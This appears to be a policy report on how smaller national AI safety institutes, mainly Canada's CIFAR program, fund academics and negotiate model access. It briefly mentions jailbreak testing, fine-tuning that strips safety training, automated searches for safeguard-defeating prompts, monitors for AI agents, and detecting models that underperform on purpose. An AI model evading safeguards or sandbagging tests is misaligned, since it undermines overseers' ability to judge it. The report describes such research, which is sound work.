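# How the Canadian, Japanese, Singaporean and Korean AI Safety Institutes Fund and Work with Academic Researchers

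## What AI safety institutes do and what outside researchers need from them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea now have institutes too, all much smaller than the British one. Each works with university researchers in a different way. Canada pays for research through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. Japan works through agreements with national research institutes, and South Korea through a consortium.

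### The institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. A test might check whether a model can help someone mount a cyberattack, or whether a user's prompts can get around its safeguards. The institutes' research, work on technical standards and cooperation with other governments all contribute to these tests or use their results.

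The lack of regulatory powers matters to researchers outside government because an institute cannot order a company to open its models to anyone and has to negotiate access instead. Araujo and colleagues thought government status had probably helped the institutes in those negotiations, since a company that refuses may face stricter rules later. They were less hopeful about the smaller institutes. In October 2024 they expected Japan to reuse tests from elsewhere, and they doubted that Canada would work at the frontier of evaluation, given its limited money, staff and access to the leading companies.

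Canada has the clearest budget of the four. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, puts the initial investment at C$50 million over five years; C$27 million goes to the research program at CIFAR. Singapore's centre began with a S$50 million grant in 2022, two years before the government designated it an AI safety institute. Japan launched its institute, J-AISI, on 14 February 2024, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024).

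| Country and institute | Founding date | Host body | Announced budget | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Office within a federal department |
| Japan: J-AISI | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Unclear in October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues | Unit within a government agency |
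| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; AI safety institute since May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million at the start; later funding unclear in October 2024 | University research centre with a government designation |
| South Korea: AI safety institute at ETRI | In the International Network by November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Outside the October 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues | Part of a state-funded laboratory |

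The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both use the acronym CAISI. The American body was formerly the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In papers on AI testing, "CAISI" without a country usually means the American body. This report calls them the "Canadian institute" and the "US centre".

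### The International Network

The institutes also belong to a common network. The idea dates from a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. They left the details open, and each government could largely decide what its own institute should do, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

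The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They included Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, but not Germany or Italy, which had. In its mission statement, the network set out to advance research, build common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results and bring in countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

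In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it, and the ten members are the same. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

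The Network's members now test models together, which fits its new name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first guidance document, which they completed around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make results comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability, and how to keep records. Singapore's institute wrote a companion piece on testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and the Canadian institute wrote one on what evaluators should disclose. The Network will work on tests of AI agents next.

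A university group can use all of this, but the Network's stated priorities include neither grants nor model access for outsiders. Agreements between pairs of institutes have a similar focus. In the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised to share information on frontier AI risks, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges.

### Money, compute, access and permission

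Here, an outside researcher is someone who works for neither an AI developer nor a safety institute, and usually has a university post. They may need money for salaries and students; computing power (compute) to run, test or train models; permission and the technical means to study a particular model (model access); and legal permission to test it.

What outside researchers need depends on the project. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers who study one don't need to ask its developer for access, but they do need enough compute to run it. A commercial chatbot runs on the company's servers, so researchers need little compute of their own, but the company decides who may use it and for what. Universities tend to have less compute than industry. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that academics can still have the expertise and independence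 to examine the largest models, if developers let them in through controlled "structured access" programs. It also warns that such programs may favour institutions that are already well placed.

Legal permission is the easiest of the four needs to overlook. A safety test often has to provoke behaviour that a company's terms of service forbid. For example, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that the rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak the models, or get them to ignore their safeguards, even to assess threats to national security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Fearing this, some researchers chose milder subjects, and some shared their findings only with close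 contacts.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to taking no legal action against good-faith research and to stop suspending accounts for it. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits could vouch for the researchers. Progress since then has been partial. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, an online version of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that OpenAI widened its protections to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

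HackerOne (2026), a security company, has since published a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes it as voluntary, so it doesn't help a researcher until the developer signs up. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

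### The levels of model access

Researchers commonly sort model access into three kinds. Black-box access lets them send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings or some ability to alter it, and white-box access gives them full access to the internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on this scheme and separately considers what the company tells evaluators about the model and how long they get to test it. In practice, an outside researcher encounters seven levels of access, in roughly this order of difficulty.

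The lowest level of access is through the public product, either a chat window or an API, which lets a program send prompts automatically. Outside researchers can use it to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in languages with little training data, a weakness they have found in released models. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published studies for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, and concluded that prompting alone suffices for many evaluations. But public safeguards can hide what a model is capable of, and usage caps may keep a sample too small for reliable statistics. Developers also change or retire models, sometimes in the middle of a study, which is why Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) called for clear and stable versions.

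Research credits give researchers approved by the developer free or discounted API use. They lower the price but don't deepen access. With enough credits, a team can estimate how often a rare failure occurs, which may take many thousands of prompts. Longpre and colleagues found company access programs underfunded and had a strong impression that personal contacts at the company helped applicants. Applicants without such contacts might never get a reply.

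A version with reduced safeguards has had less training to refuse, or runs without the filters that screen prompts and answers. If the public model gives no useful help with a cyberattack, the reduced version can show whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking the help. It also shows what users could do if they disabled the safeguards. A developer can offer it through an API without releasing the parameters, a point that *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) makes about models without safety mitigations.

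With fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on their own data. They can use it to test how little extra training undoes a model's safety training, and several teams have shown that safeguards can be removed through companies' own fine-tuning services. Companies therefore already sell part of this level of access, but they do not ordinarily sell fine-tuning without their content filters or training towards an objective that the researcher defines.

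Pre-release access lets testers check a new model for dangerous capabilities while the developer can still delay the launch, though they may only be able to send prompts and read the answers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most such evaluations. Testers often get much less. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

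A still deeper level of access covers the parameters, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and the activations, the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Researchers with this access can check whether the activations look different when a model does badly on a test on purpose. *Beyond Release* (2025) observes that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, often requires this level of access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box methods on a closed commercial model. The evidence that such methods find more problems comes from open models. Academics therefore usually have to choose between studying a model at this level and studying the systems with millions of users, where a flaw does the most immediate harm.

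The last level is internal company documents: records of training data, full reports of the company's own tests, and details of how its safeguards work. Researchers can use them to check whether the evidence behind a published safety claim supports it. METR, an independent evaluator, once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

That is beginning to change. By September 2026, key companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for those evaluators to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. But the letter concerns evaluation organizations that work inside a company, whose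 situation differs from that of a professor with a two-year grant.

### Why a grant is not enough

A grant can pay for API use and for the fine-tuning that companies sell. It can also buy the compute researchers need to run an open-weight model with full access to its internals. Deeper access to a closed model requires the developer's agreement, which a funder cannot compel.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to login details that stay active after a test has ended. Even modest access can leak secrets, because an outsider who sees the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can work out facts about its size and design. Supervising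 visitors also takes staff time.

Charnock and colleagues take these risks seriously but think that companies could already offer grey-box access safely by using API controls and confidentiality agreements. If they are right, much of the remaining difficulty is deciding who qualifies. Companies that choose the researchers themselves may favour friendly ones, and *Beyond Release* adds that choosing researchers by priority field can miss unforeseen contributions. Mozilla's answer was a program with an independent mediator.

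A safety institute looks like a plausible mediator, since some institutes already have access that universities lack. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have given the UK institute and the US centre several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the design. But the companies gave this access to government testers, and an institute would presumably need the developer's consent again to extend it to a university team.

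Without such an arrangement, lack of access affects what researchers choose to study. Bucknall and Trager found that some had dropped whole lines of research because they lacked access, including work on behaviour that only the most capable models show. More money would let those researchers run larger studies of the models they can already use.

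## Canada's research program at CIFAR

CIFAR is a charity in Toronto that funds research in many fields. In November 2024, the government chose it to run an AI safety research program. CIFAR already ran the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a federal program that helps universities pay for AI professors and their labs. Many of the chairs work with one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The safety program draws many of its advisers and funded researchers from this community.

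### From the federal budget to CIFAR

CIFAR's C$27 million is 54% of the C$50 million that the government first gave the Canadian institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, an entry in the federal register of such payments, dates the agreement from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. It is a contribution agreement, which differs from a plain grant under federal rules because the recipient must meet conditions and account for what it spends.

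The department expects the research to add to scientific knowledge and skills, bring together universities, companies and public bodies, train researchers, and give policymakers material they can use. Its expected results do not include a particular study, test or tool.

The other C$23 million has to cover everything else the institute does, including its office and its work with the National Research Council, the federal research organization. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls the CIFAR money the "investigator-led" stream, which means researchers propose the questions. In the second stream, the government directs the projects.

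### Who chooses the projects

CIFAR describes its program as independent, and it does seem to choose projects independently. Two co-directors lead the science. Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studies the security and privacy of machine learning. Catherine Régis, of the Université de Montréal and Mila, is a law professor who works on health care and AI governance. They also chair a research council, which is separate from the National Research Council.

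CIFAR has described the council's power in two ways. Its program page gives the council an advisory role, but according to Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, the council would meet monthly to "set priorities and make funding decisions". Most likely, CIFAR formally awards the money and the council's judgment usually determines who gets it.

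The council had eleven members, including the two co-directors, when CIFAR announced it in February 2025. Eight of them belonged to Amii, Mila or Vector, according to the biographies in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025). The other three came from CIFAR, the University of British Columbia and the National Research Council. None came from the department that pays for the program or from an AI developer.

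The government still influences the topics. Applicants to the second round of grants had to explain how their project fit the Canadian institute's research priorities, which include AI-generated content, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and the governance of risk. But the council and outside experts reviewed the proposals, and CIFAR's published process had no stage at which the department approved individual projects. Researchers can also expect to publish, since Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the program's work would generally be public and open source.

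A council of leading researchers in a small field will sometimes include people who want to apply for its grants. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, joined the council in February 2025 and won one of the first grants that June. Funders normally exclude members from decisions on their own proposals. CIFAR did not explain in its grant announcement how the council had handled McIlraith's proposal.

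### The first Catalyst grants

CIFAR has used the name "Catalyst" for small AI research grants since at least 2020. The first call for safety projects closed on 27 February 2025, less than four months after the government launched the institute, and CIFAR announced ten winners on 4 June. Each received C$100,000 for one year. Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that a grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. A team that hired two from the grant alone could spend at most C$50,000 on each, which would leave nothing for compute.

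CIFAR sorted the ten projects into three groups. Two projects deal with misinformation. Four are meant to make large models more trustworthy, for example by finding their weaknesses automatically or removing private information the models have memorized. The last four concern AI in use. In one, Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing a safety system for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

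All ten teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so the first round mostly gave additional money to people CIFAR already supported. This overlap is to be expected because the chairs include many of the country's best-known AI researchers.

### The second call

The second call, which opened on 3 October 2025, broadened the program. CIFAR sought projects led by social scientists and humanists on subjects such as how governments should oversee advanced AI, how it affects work and relationships, and what "human values" means in different cultures. It offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. A full grant is worth C$140,000, which is more than a first-round grant in total but less per year.

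CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* sets out the rules:

- One or two principal investigators could apply, and each needed a faculty post at a Canadian university.
- The lead investigator had to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities, which CIFAR defined widely enough to include economics and law.
- Computer scientists could join a team but not lead it. CIFAR offered to introduce applicants to researchers in other disciplines.

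The council and outside experts scored each proposal on five criteria:

| Criterion | Share of score |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility, including time, resources and expertise | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

Societal impact counts for more than twice as much as the applicants' research record, which should help younger researchers and people new to AI safety. Winners must report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. They also present their findings to the council and at the program's annual meeting.

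CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but funded eight. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) put the total at more than C$1 million, an average of more than C$125,000 per grant. Six full grants would have cost only C$840,000, so CIFAR evidently found extra money for the additional projects.

The eight teams are quite different from the first ten. Only two list a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. One team, led by Victoria Lemieux at the University of British Columbia, is working with Indigenous partners on a way for communities to govern AI and their own data. Another, led by the economist Jesse Perla at the same university, is studying how to certify AI systems for particular professional roles, much as a regulator licenses a person. Michael Inzlicht, at the University of Toronto, is testing whether a chatbot that sounds caring leads people to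 trust its medical judgment too much.

### Solution Networks

Solution Networks are larger and more applied. A network has two co-directors and up to four other members, and its task is to build something that people outside universities can use. CIFAR launched the first two in November 2025 with C$700,000 each over two years.

One network is building a free, open-source tool to help courts spot evidence and legal documents that may be AI-generated. The network's co-directors are Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who also shared in a first-round Catalyst grant, and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo. The intended users include people who represent themselves and cannot pay an expert to examine a video. Grossman wants the tool to indicate when its results are uncertain, and thinks it would help even if it solved only half of the problem (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches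 new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

The second network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Models trained on standard English can misclassify ordinary Pidgin as abuse, so automated moderation may remove harmless posts. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the team, which includes researchers at two Nigerian universities. They plan to produce the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin. Volunteers in Nigeria will help check the data and the models. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) shares the cost.

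Much of a network's money pays for people's time. Under its general terms for Solution Networks, CIFAR provides C$60,000 a year for each co-director, C$25,000 for each other member and up to C$60,000 for the direct costs of building the solution, for a total of up to C$280,000 a year for a full team of six. If the safety networks follow the same terms, about a fifth of that total is available for software, data, compute and other direct costs.

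In 2026 CIFAR invited proposals for up to three more networks, with a deadline of 21 April. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), a notice for its own staff, describes two streams. The first is for reducing the risks of AI-generated content and requires most of the team to work in Canada. The second is for AI safety in the Global South and requires at least one team member there and one in Canada. Every team must include someone from Amii, Mila or Vector. CIFAR would not consider proposals that were purely technical or mainly aimed to advance a field of study.

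CIFAR had announced no winners by early June 2026, judging by its news list. It announced the winners of the first call seven months after the deadline. At the same pace, it would announce the new networks in late November 2026.

### How much CIFAR has committed

In 2025, CIFAR awarded ten grants of C$100,000 and two of C$700,000. These add up to C$2.4 million, the same total given in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). In early 2026, CIFAR added the second Catalyst round and four alignment projects that are part of a British-led funding program.

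| Award | Announced | Projects | Sum for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1,000,000 |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1,400,000 |
| Alignment projects | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year | C$660,000 |
| Second Catalyst grants | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | C$1,000,000 to C$1,120,000 |
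| All awards | | 24 | | C$4.06 million to C$4.18 million |

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had committed about 15% of its C$27 million to named projects. The share rises to about 17% if it includes the full C$1 million that CIFAR promised to the British-led program (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The alignment projects may receive a second year of funding, which would raise the share further. IDRC's contribution lowers it, because part of the money for the Pidgin network does not come from the C$27 million.

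Almost a third of the agreement's term had passed by then, so awards to projects were running at about half the pace needed to spend the whole sum by March 2029. A slow start is normal for a new program, which has to appoint a council and run a competition before it can pay anyone. CIFAR also doesn't have to spend all of the remaining money on grants, because it needs staff, helps teams recruit postdoctoral researchers and pays for meetings.

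The three national institutes also do safety work as partners in the program. Amii built a five-person team in 2025 to study the weaknesses of advanced models and design safeguards, according to *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026). Mila has an AI Safety Studio that works on the risks of companion chatbots, and Vector has tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. CIFAR lists the work at Mila and Vector among the program's 2025 achievements. The ten Catalyst grants and two networks account for the whole C$2.4 million, so the money for that work must come from another part of the program or from the institutes themselves.

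### What C$14,000 of compute can buy

Second-round teams may spend no more than 20% of their project's costs on compute. With a full grant of C$70,000 a year, the limit is C$14,000 a year, or C$28,000 over two years.

Whether the money is enough depends on the kind of study. If a team rents the specialized processors (GPUs) that run large models at C$4 an hour each, its C$14,000 would pay for 3,500 hours, or one GPU for almost five months or eight GPUs for 18 days. That is enough to run many open-weight models and fine-tune the smaller ones, but far too little to train a large model from scratch.

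A team that uses a commercial model pays by the amount of text instead. If a short exchange costs two cents, C$14,000 buys 700,000 exchanges. An experiment in which 2,000 voters each have five conversations of ten exchanges would use 100,000 exchanges and cost C$2,000. The cap should rarely limit surveys and behavioural experiments, which make up much of the second round.

It matters more for tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks and may use a great deal of text in a single attempt. At C$5 an attempt, the same C$14,000 pays for 2,800 attempts, so a team comparing seven models on 40 tasks could repeat each task only ten times with each model, too few to measure a rare failure.

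The cap on compute may not cover every computing expense. CIFAR lists computer hardware and software as a separate expense category with no limit of its own, and it is unclear whether fees for a commercial model count as software or as compute. Professors can also apply for time on publicly funded academic computers. Applicants who need compute have to describe how they will get it, and a team without a convincing plan may lose points because "resources available" is part of the feasibility score.

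### The projects and the models they need

None of CIFAR's calls or award announcements offers researchers access to models they could not otherwise study. The second Catalyst call offers money and help with recruitment. The terms for Solution Networks also include meetings with outside experts and administrative support. Only the four alignment projects receive specialized compute and expert help, through the British-led program.

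CIFAR has also said little about which models the teams study or how they obtain them. Judging by the teams' methods, most are unlikely to need special permission for access.

For CIPHER, one of the two first-round projects on misinformation, Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building a tool to detect foreign interference campaigns. It combines a model that can analyse several kinds of media with the judgment of human experts. After training it, the team will give it to a network of civil society organizations around the world. The project's main constraints are probably finding good examples of propaganda and people who can recognize it. An open-weight model could serve as the starting point.

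Gauthier Gidel's project at Mila depends more on access to models. Gidel wants to automate the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, using methods that researchers first developed to fool image-recognition systems. Attackers of those systems usually use the model's parameters to calculate which tiny changes to the pixels will most affect its answer. Text is harder because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but the most direct versions of the method still need the parameters. Gidel's team can get the parameters of open-weight models, and could then try the successful prompts on commercial models if the companies' terms allow it.

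Two other first-round projects probably need the same kind of access, because they change or train a model. Mijung Park, at the University of British Columbia, is looking for ways to make image generators forget private or sexual material from their training data. Yoshua Bengio, at Mila, is training models to infer the hidden reasons behind a statement, aiming to build a monitor for AI agents.

Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto may need only ordinary access to a chatbot. They are studying whether people become easier to persuade when they talk about politics with the same chatbot repeatedly. They will compare a representative sample of voters who take part in several rounds with people who have only one conversation. They will also vary whether the chatbot tailors its messages to what a person said before. Their main risk is that the developer changes or withdraws the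 model between rounds, because they could not then tell whether a change in the results came from growing familiarity or from the new model. An open-weight model would remove this risk, but it might be less persuasive than the chatbots voters use.

The Pidgin network can test any public model by sending prompts and scoring the answers, but to correct the bias in a commercial model, it has to persuade the developer to use its toolkit.

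Few results have appeared. In January 2026, Davidson still described CIPHER as under development. The first ten grants were for one year from mid-2025, and papers often come out well after a grant ends. The second-round projects had until 31 March 2026 to start.

Some of these researchers can now get cheaper access to Anthropic's Claude models, though not through CIFAR. In July 2026 Anthropic committed C$10 million to research in Canada, including credits for Claude, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. The partners include Amii, Mila, Vector and the University of Toronto, where many of CIFAR's grant holders work. The stated purpose is "beneficial and responsible applications of AI", which may or may not cover studies in which researchers try to make Claude misbehave. A team that used these credits to test Claude would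 also be relying on Claude's developer to pay for the test.

### Criticism of the program's size and priorities

The program's budget is very small compared with the industry it studies. Lowey compared its C$27 million with Amazon's expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, mostly on AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the program's budget in about two hours. Régis agreed that the gap was a problem without an easy solution, but argued that it would only grow if governments stopped funding independent research.

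Papernot replied that public money would go further if developers paid more of the cost of checking their own systems, and that some of CIFAR's research could help make that happen. With the right cryptography, a company could prove that its model has a certain property, and outsiders could verify the proof with little effort and without repeating the test. This is a reasonable long-term aim, but it wouldn't help a team that needs to test a model this year. Papernot also worried about compute, saying that even the C$2 billion the federal government had promised for AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat".

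Amazon's spending is mostly on data centres, so other federal spending on AI is a fairer comparison. In September 2026 the government announced C$150 million for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The funding for this one organization is more than five times CIFAR's safety budget. Canada is evidently willing to spend large sums in the name of AI safety, and has put most of the money into building a model rather than into many small university projects.

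The AI Chairs also receive much more per person than Catalyst grant recipients. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, reported C$24 million for 42 new or renewed chairs, an average of about C$570,000. This partly answers the complaint that Catalyst grants are too small. Every team in the first round included a chair, so C$100,000 could pay for an extra project in a lab that already had money. This argument is weaker for the second round, in which six of the eight teams had no chair and the annual grant was smaller.

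Another objection is to what the program left out. When it began, the co-directors said it would focus on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, and not on the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also excluded the environmental effects of AI, to keep a limited budget on safety. People who think the most extreme risks deserve the most attention will see the exclusion of threats to human survival as a serious mistake.

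In practice the program has been broader than that. The first grants already funded Bengio's work on a monitor for AI agents and a project by Gillian Hadfield, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Vector, on teaching agents to reason about human norms. The alignment projects followed in February 2026, and CIFAR now lists loss of human control among the risks the program addresses. Still, the alignment projects account for only about 16% of the money committed by March 2026.

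CIFAR could be criticized for asking for usefulness too early, mainly because of a gap between its Catalyst grants and its Solution Networks. The Catalyst grants exist partly to support risky, original ideas, although the second round gave societal impact the greatest weight. The Solution Networks are meant for work that is ready to leave the laboratory, and CIFAR turns away proposals that mainly seek new knowledge. A researcher whose one-year Catalyst project produces a promising scientific result, but not yet a tool, has no obvious next grant to apply for within the program.

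### The June 2026 strategy

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 4 June 2026, the Government of Canada promised another C$50 million to expand the Canadian institute. The money is for tracking new risks, advancing technical research and carrying out transparent evaluations of AI models.

When the government committed this C$50 million, it did not assign any of it to CIFAR. If it divided the new money as it divided the first C$50 million, CIFAR would receive another C$27 million. CIFAR's share seems likely to be smaller, though, because only one of the stated purposes, technical research, clearly overlaps with what it funds. The institute's own staff or the National Research Council could track risks and test models. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed the plan on the day the plan came out.

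CIFAR gains more clearly from another part of the strategy. The government promised to fund roughly 70 more appointments under the AI Chairs program and to spend C$130 million turning AI research into businesses, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The new chairs could choose to work on safety, but the announcement doesn't require it.

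The strategy may also ease the shortage of compute, because the government plans to build a "world-leading supercomputer" by 2031. But CIFAR's present agreement ends in March 2029, so the current grant holders will probably have finished before they could use it.

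## Canada's government projects and agreements with AI companies

In the Canadian institute's second research stream, the government chooses the questions and the National Research Council, which has its own laboratories and scientists, runs the projects. The institute also has a research partnership with the AI developer Cohere and has negotiated with OpenAI. Canada's cybersecurity agency has obtained a restricted model from Anthropic. These kinds of arrangements could give university researchers the model access that CIFAR's grants don't include, but only if the developers and the government extended it to them.

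### The National Research Council projects

When the government launched the institute in November 2024, it planned to involve the wider research and business community in assessing risks, testing systems and writing guidance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). About a year later, the institute had started 13 projects under a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council, according to the briefing note by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The note is dated September 2025 but mentions events from that November, so the count is probably from late 2025. CIFAR had announced 12 projects by then. The government does not appear to have published budgets for the 13 projects, so it is unclear whether the National Research Council stream or the CIFAR stream spends more on research.

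According to the note, the projects include work on safe robotic automation, the risks of AI agents that act on their own, and detecting deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that imitate a real person. The deepfake work fits the institute's role in the International Network, where Canada and Australia lead the research on AI-generated content. The institute is also developing evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

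CIFAR's grant holders work on similar subjects, including AI agents, automated laboratories and fake evidence in court, so some would be natural partners. The note mentions unnamed "domestic and international partners", which may well include universities. Without a public list of projects, outsiders can't tell which universities take part, what they receive or whether they may publish the results. Academics also have no obvious way to join, because the government does not seem to run open competitions for this stream as CIFAR does for its own.

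It is also unclear which models the National Research Council tests. When the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute opened, The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the institute's mandate included testing models, but the government had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before release. In July 2026 the institute's website mentioned joint testing with other countries' institutes but listed no agreement with a developer.

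### The agreement with Cohere

In June 2025, Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced a partnership with Canada's federal government. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reports that Cohere said it would help the government use AI in its operations and work with the Canadian institute on the practical risks of AI and better safeguards for models.

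The government then signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in August. Its stated aims were to find uses for AI in the public service and build Canada's commercial ability to use and export the technology, as Jerome (2025) reported in *Feds sign MOU with Cohere Inc., highlighting protection of ‘digital sovereignty’*. Neither aim concerns safety, yet the department's briefing note presents the memorandum as an example of the institute's work with industry on safety research and testing. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes the August agreement as building on the June partnership, so the safety research may be part of the earlier partnership only.

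The government does not appear to have published the memorandum, so it is unclear whether the institute's staff can study Cohere's models more closely than a paying customer can. There is no public evidence that the agreement gives university researchers any access to the models. They can still study several of them without it, because Cohere has released those models' parameters for non-commercial use.

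The UK government did publish its own agreement with Cohere, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*. In it, Cohere promises to give fellows its latest models and expert support for research on social problems. The section on security is much looser and mentions research with the UK institute only as a possibility. The memorandum still shows that a government can include model access for a particular group of researchers in such an agreement.

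Outside access would be especially useful because the Canadian government has a commercial interest in Cohere's success. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the bank RBC and the telecommunications company Bell among Cohere's partners, so a serious flaw in Cohere's models could affect important services. If the institute found such a flaw, the finding would embarrass a company whose exports the government wants to promote. University researchers with the same access could check the institute's tests and would have less reason to play down a bad result.

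### OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it, partly to decide whether to tell the police. The company did not tell the police, and the shooter later used a second account.

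Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March, and afterwards promised to ask the Canadian institute for advice. News reports differed on what the institute would examine. According to a Canadian Press story carried by the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM, it would examine the company's "model". According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, it would examine a report that OpenAI had promised to write about its new systems for identifying dangerous users and people who repeatedly break its rules. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, it would examine the company's new safety protocols.

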